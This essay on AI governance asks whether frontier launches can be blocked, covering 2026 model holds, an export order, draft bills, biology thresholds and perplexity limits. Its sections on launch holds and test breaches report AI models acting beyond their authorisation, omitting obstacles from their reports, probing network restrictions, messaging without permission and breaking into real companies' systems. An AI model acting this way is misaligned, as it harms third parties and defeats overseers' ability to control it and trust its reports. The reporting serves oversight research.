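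A fixed wait lengthens development by a larger proportion as AI research speeds up. If a generation of models takes T days to develop and all work on capabilities stops for w days, development takes (T + w)/T times as long. If T is 180, a 14-day wait adds about 8% and a 90-day wait adds 50%. If AI systems cut T to 30, the same waits add 47% and 300%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Such a speed-up is a realistic possibility. WPXI reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI.

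Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei offers no real argument that safe AI is possible and does not explain how the company would notice if this belief were wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant country. The question is fair because the worry about authoritarian states disappears if those states stop too, and the case against a pause then depends on the benefits and on the undefended belief about safety.

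According to Deutscher, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote within hours of the essay that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Karnofsky had expected rivals to welcome a slowdown at Anthropic as a chance to get ahead. OpenAI's response is weak evidence against that, although Karnofsky was talking about a full withdrawal, not a six-week delay.

### Companies that help write the rules

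AI companies may profit from rules that they help design. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. But even a sincere company will find it easier to recommend rules it already follows. If a law requires evaluators, audits and waiting periods, Anthropic will have had more practice with them than a new competitor.

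Some of the proposals are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants to keep liability and let states pass stricter laws, which would expose Anthropic to extra costs. Regulators could also block Anthropic's training runs, just as they could block any other company's.

The voluntary measures deserve more suspicion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. The delay was not new, because the company had told investors about a postponement of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors rewarded the announcement.

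The legal versions could fail too. thezvi doubts that any requirement for risk reports could be written to prevent an unwilling company from gaming it, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own policy. thezvi also says that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The proposals therefore depend on a legislature willing to create a regulator with enough independence and expertise to overrule the companies.

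### Agreements between competitors

A slowdown that companies arrange among themselves may be illegal. After the September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Days later, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

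To customers, an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to sell less. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

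A company that delays a model on its own faces less legal risk than companies that agree to delay together, since the relevant US law targets agreements. This favours unilateral steps like Anthropic's, but rivals don't have to copy them. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid both problems, because companies would be obeying the government instead of coordinating with each other. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in September, Alberto reports, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

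### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can work without its computers, and a software maker is more resilient if it repairs security holes quickly. Resilience acts on the last step in the chain from building an agent to lasting damage, by containing the harm.

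Resilience helps even when no one can identify the reckless developer, predict what a model will do or recall weights that are already public. It also helps against other dangers, so the money is not wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, institutions have some time to prepare.

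If AI systems can cause harm faster than institutions adapt, resilience will help much less, and it cannot help after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to recover. Karnofsky wrote his playbook for that kind of case, in which dangerous systems might become far more capable within months. Resilience therefore works better alongside blocking launches than in place of it, because it can reduce the damage from the launches that get through.

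## Can anyone block a launch?

In 2012, Karnofsky had no real cases against which to test his preference for security measures, but there are now several. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back a model, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models already in use.

### Holds that companies chose

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security holes, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair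 the holes in their systems before attackers had a similar model.

No rule forced Anthropic to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, states that the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written framework for catastrophic risks. The hold did not cover internal use. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, a check it had not run on any earlier model.

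Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but has much stronger safeguards. The public waited 63 days, until Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the final month.

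Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the model after internal testing turned up problems. Some accounts list the decision under October, which is when OpenAI had planned to release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it told users about the work it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it sometimes carried on with a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools when this could be risky.

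OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the halt. OpenAI itself had set the standard, run the tests and decided that the new model passed. It is hard to tell how much safer the successor is. In its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates it about level with the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

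OpenAI has stopped training as well as releases. It paused some model development for two weeks in the summer after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. In September it halted training of its most powerful models because an agent had found a loophole in its internet restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting the models off from the internet.

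Google's limits on Gemini 4 Argon were milder, and no failure prompted them. Google announced the model on 30 September but at first gave it only to trusted testers and security specialists. According to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, product lead Tulsee Doshi told CNBC that starting this way "gives us more confidence" and let defenders use a model trained for cyber defence early. Thousands of Google employees were already using it. Google opened it to paying customers thirteen days after the announcement. Earlier in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, starting with some of its cybersecurity customers.

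These companies could all keep doing business. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement, and Anthropic still had its Opus models. A company gives up much less by holding back one model than by accepting a general pause, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether a company would accept one.

### The export order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers because it could not reliably check who was a foreign national. Its other models stayed available.

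Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities.

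Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 when given the same tasks. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the order took away only capabilities that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong reason to want that result, but other people can repeat the tests because most of the models are commercially available.

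The government eased the hold on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

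The legal basis for all this was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item and takes effect immediately. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

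It is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over model weights would probably qualify. But a customer who types a prompt sees only the reply, not the weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

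The department might answer that a foreign rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the same reasoning would apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exempt object code, even though engineers can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, although the order covered foreigners from everywhere. And in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if the law already covered it.

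Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a court to settle any of this. On 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can track. In this case, Anthropic's control of access served as the chokepoint, and by midnight nobody could use either model. The paper's objection is much stronger when someone else already has the weights.

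A rough calculation shows what the power to recall a model is worth. Suppose that a flaw in a model leads to a serious attack at random, on average once in every 30 days that the model is available. The chance of at least one attack in 90 days is

1 − e^(−90/30) ≈ 95%

If the government has the model withdrawn after three days and the developer fixes the flaw, the chance falls to

1 − e^(−3/30) ≈ 10%

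For an open-weight model, the chance stays at 95% after the recall because people already have copies. The attack rate is invented, but the difference between the two kinds of model does not depend on it.

Acting quickly helps only if the government restricts the right model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. This doesn't prove that the order was politically motivated, but nothing in the procedure would have prevented a politically motivated order. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger and applied no published standard.

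Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards). The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the jailbreak. Anthropic says Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first measure. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, though it would be wise for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

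### Requests from the White House

Twelve days after the export order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A few trusted partners would get it first, with officials "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

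OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic had just refused a government request, and the government had responded with an order that shut down Anthropic's best models. Any company would have taken that into account.

The standing arrangement for government review is also voluntary in name. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, and officials then worked on a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework was close to final by 29 July, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), which listed several open questions, including what counts as a frontier model and whether companies could really decline. Google took part in the voluntary review with Gemini 4 Argon. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised officials early access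 to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test it.

Early access is useful even if officials can't forbid a release, since a company that learns of a serious flaw will usually want to fix it. But early access doesn't help if the company disagrees that the flaw is serious, as Anthropic did in June. Officials would then have to rely on the export rules, with all their legal problems.

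### How long the holds lasted

| Model | Who held it back | Means | Length | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own decision | 63 days | Fable 5, a newer model with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export-control letter | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | A new classifier and talks with the government |
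| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Request | A "preview period" | A planned wider release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own decision | 50 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Its own decision | 13 days | Release to paying customers |

The public never got Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra, so in a narrow sense both holds succeeded. But customers had something similar or better within about nine weeks. OpenAI also hoped to build later models on the base of GPT-6.1, so it had not given up on most of the work.

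The companies' holds on launches applied mainly to customers. Anthropic and Google let their own staff use the restricted models, although internal use is also a launch and can go wrong. Commerce's order covered internal use, but only by foreigners. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

Karnofsky had argued that a security measure, unlike a theory, can work without the developer's cooperation. The June order was the only test of this, because it was the only time an outsider stopped a company that wanted to go ahead. The order worked within hours, but Anthropic had strong reasons to obey even an order it thought mistaken, because it depended on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The reckless programmer of 2012 might have neither reason, and officials would first have to find out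 that the project existed.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company said that a unilateral pause might make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

The company also gave blunter explanations. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

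These are reasonable arguments against pausing alone, but they were about as strong when Anthropic made the promise. It always had competitors, and nobody could count on them to stop. By 2026 Anthropic had more to lose by keeping the promise.

A company that can rewrite its own promise will tend to keep it only while pausing costs less than rewriting. Let L be what the company loses in each month of a pause, m the number of months the safety work needs, and R the damage to its reputation if it drops the promise. A company that cares only about its own losses will pause if

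m × L < R

If L is $1 billion and R is $3 billion, the promise can be relied on for a pause of up to three months, but not if the safety work needs a year. Closer competition increases L, which shortens the longest pause that anyone can count on. The holds of 2026 fit this pattern, since all those with known dates lasted less than ten weeks. This calculation leaves out the sincere concern that many people at these companies seem to have, which would make them accept larger losses.

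Anthropic let its staff start using Mythos Preview the day it published the new policy. The old promise might not have stopped the model, because Anthropic later judged that catastrophic risk remained low. But it made that judgement under the new policy. It also judged that AI was not yet dramatically speeding up its own development, though it said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

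Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and in November it delayed training its next model. So a company can show restraint without having promised to. But outsiders can no longer cite the promise when they press Anthropic to show restraint.

### Laws in force

California's SB 53, the best-known American law on frontier models, doesn't let any official block a launch. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but if they do, they can release any model they like. A company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026.

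*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that if lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 deliberately trusts companies to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, so that the state can check their claims and write better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

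The Carnegie report recommends that California go beyond SB 53 by building up its capacity to evaluate models, making sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that automate AI research. One of the writers has since become Anthropic's head of global affairs, and a member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI, but the recommendations would give both companies more to do.

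SB 53 might indirectly block a launch. If a company's report revealed an obvious danger, staff, customers or federal officials could press the company to wait. But someone with the power to act would have to read the report in time, and a company that is determined to launch can publish a frank description of the risks and go ahead.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger formal powers. Under Article 93 of the text adopted in 2024, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before they launch, so the Commission would usually act on a model already in use, as Commerce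 did in June. A recall would also apply only to the European market, so a company could comply while leaving the model on elsewhere.

### Bills on blocking models

Rozenshtein argued in June that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Members of both parties have since worked on legislation. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on catastrophic AI risks.

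Anthropic has written a bill too. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a procedure with several stages:

1. An independent evaluator from a Commerce Department register examines the company. The company may pay the evaluator, but not according to the result.
2. The evaluator finds an imminent threat that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
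3. The evaluator informs the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
4. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and the judge decides.

No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Anthropic's draft sets 50 people and $1 billion as the minimum for a block, and the threat must also be imminent. SB 53 has similar figures, but California uses them to define which risks a company must assess and report. Probably none of the 2026 holds would have met the draft's standard. Amazon's method for getting around Fable 5 exposed minor vulnerabilities, and OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its instructions and was not always open about what it had done. Mythos Preview comes closest, since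 a criminal might well have used it to cause $1 billion in damage, but before its release a judge would have had trouble calling any particular attack imminent.

The word "imminent" matters more than the figures. Suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of leading to a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion

That is twice the draft's threshold. But a judge who takes "imminent" in its ordinary sense would probably refuse to suspend the model, because there is a 98% chance that no such attack will happen. Most of the danger from a frontier launch is like this, at least until something has gone wrong. A bill that let the judge weigh the size of a possible disaster against its probability would work better, although companies would object, with some reason, that nobody can estimate such probabilities well.

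Anthropic has much to gain from this draft, under which Commerce could not have issued the June order without first getting an evaluator's finding and then a judge's agreement. Its competitors also have good reason to want a judge involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson who called the proposals "sensible policies", and reports that the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. The administration can already shut down a model with a letter, so it may see little reason to sign a law that would require a judge's approval.

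## Can a dangerous agent be recognised before launch?

A rule against unsafe launches needs a test for "unsafe", and Karnofsky did not propose one in 2012. Without a test, a regulator who can block any model has to guess which ones to block. If the test could come only from a theory of safe goals, security measures would depend on the work Karnofsky wanted them to replace.

A test can measure what a model is able to do or how it tends to behave. Measuring ability requires no theory of the model's goals. A model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is safe in that respect, whatever its goals and whoever uses it. Behaviour is harder to judge because testers see only a sample of it and need some reason to think the model will act the same way in untested situations. Good behaviour in tests may not be reason enough, as in Yudkowsky's example of an imaginary AI that made people happy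 in 10,000 trials and then covered the world with smiles.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, without relying on a theory, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The second claim is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and assessments of the current models. This reasoning from experience is weakest for a model that differs a lot from its predecessors.

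Capability tests can help a regulator find models that could do serious harm. To approve one, the regulator also needs evidence about its behaviour or the safeguards around it, and specialists like those Yudkowsky wanted could help judge that evidence.

### Breaches during testing

In the summer of 2026, four companies learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The cases show how quickly leading developers could recognise a dangerous agent once it was running.

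OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the longest account. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. They closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume, but the agents found new routes within days. The break-in at Hugging Face began around 10 July.

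Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first signs, and its staff linked its models to the attack the next day.

OpenAI already had monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a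 test. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted access to the weights of the model mainly responsible. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three breached organisations. The earliest breach dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had already released two of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

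Only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of seeing at least one breach in 1,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

If runs were independent, testers would need about 70,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. The real runs were not independent, since four of the six breaches came from the same test scenario. But the calculation shows why a few hundred well-behaved runs are weak evidence about rare behaviour, and why software has to do much of the reading.

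Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. This is a reasonable description of the runs in which a model mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs that model eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic has promised more continuous monitoring of test records and more rigorous checks on the outside firms that help run its tests.

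One of those firms, Irregular, had run the tests that led to all three of Anthropic's incidents. It also worked for Meta and Google. According to Reuters (2026), Meta said on 5 August that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had hacked another company. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* adds that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and did not name the affected company or disclose whether data had been exposed. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company decides to weaken a model's safeguards for a test.

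Google took the longest to disclose its breaches. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the affected AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said Irregular had since changed its testing processes.

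Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* gives Google's reasons for staying silent. Google said that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security holes and report them to the owner. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look.

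| Company | When the breaches happened | How the company found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From about 10 July | Its own alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | By late July | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

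None of the four companies stopped its model before it entered someone else's systems. Most of them also found out because others shared what they knew. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed its breach, and it contacted Irregular on 27 July, around the time Irregular notified the other companies. If OpenAI had stayed silent for seven weeks, as Google did, the other breaches might have gone unnoticed for longer. This is a good reason to require prompt disclosure, even of incidents that did little damage.

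### Checks before the first run

A check at public release would not have prevented any harm a model did while its developer was still testing it. In OpenAI's case, that check would never have happened, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype the company never planned to release. Checks therefore have to come before staff use a model for real work and before testers give it tools.

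This is a problem for the first test. Developers run it because they do not know what the model can do, so they also do not know how strong the test environment needs to be. They usually remove safeguards to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests. A model may therefore be much more dangerous during testing than when customers use it.

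Developers can assume the worst by containing each new model as though it were far more capable than the last, testing it first without any network access, and relaxing the limits as results come in. Anthropic now thinks that test environments increasingly need to be as secure as any other system its models run in. It also reviews models before internal use.

Training can provide earlier warnings. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and found that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as the run went on. If someone had been watching these rates, OpenAI might have had reason to worry before the cybersecurity tests began.

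### Anthropic's biology thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance, along with the precautions it will take once a model reaches that level. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. Thresholds are useful to regulators because whether a model has reached one is a more specific question than whether it is "unsafe", and people can investigate it before anyone gets hurt.

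Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

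The precautions depend on who is using the model. Fable, the public version, blocks most biological research tasks. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply to use Mythos instead (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In November 2026 it found that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short. thezvi quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirty-two participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements, and 27 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus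 5.5.

Other results were less impressive. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas. These are good reasons to think it could not replace a rare expert. But the estimate of working days saved had nearly doubled, and thezvi, who agreed with the decision, complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. A threshold with no stated number leaves the developer a lot of room for judgement.

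The developer can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did in August when it updated its definition of CB-2. A year earlier, in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had argued that governments, academics and civil society should help to set and oversee thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone. They described Google's separate early-warning level for cyberattacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had already passed. A lower level like this is worth copying because it gives people time to prepare before a model reaches the dangerous one.

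Outsiders can question a developer's judgement, but checking it properly takes a lot of work. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depended heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. A regulator that wanted to repeat the assessment for every new model would need a steady supply of expert biologists.

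### Perplexity as a shared limit

Thresholds like CB-2 cover dangers that somebody has thought of. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed adding limits based partly on a general measure of how good a model is. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that new abilities mostly come from improvements in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text.

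Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text that its developer has kept out of the training data. Suppose the text has N tokens, and the model gave probability p₁ to the token that really came first, p₂ to the next one, and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

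Pachocki published scores on a body of OpenAI's internal code. Converted with natural logarithms, they look like this:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
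| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI systems. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Developers would also agree on how to test such models and look for holes in the arguments for their safety by the time anyone first uses them. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

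A great advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it before the model has ever used a tool, and without a theory of safe goals. The proposal uses this test of capability to stop development, but lifting the limit would take safety research that improves how well people can monitor and understand AI systems.

The measure leaves out everything that happens after pre-training, which Pachocki admits is a weakness. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved in that time mainly because the company taught them to reason and improved their post-training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

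Comparing companies is also hard, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total error of 200 in natural-log units. If one model's system splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their log-perplexities will be 0.8 and 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte instead:

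200 / (1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29

Both models would then get the same score. Microsoft also published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which can be compared with OpenAI's figures because both companies used the same test text and tokens. Most pairs of companies could not make this comparison without sharing private data or agreeing on a common text.

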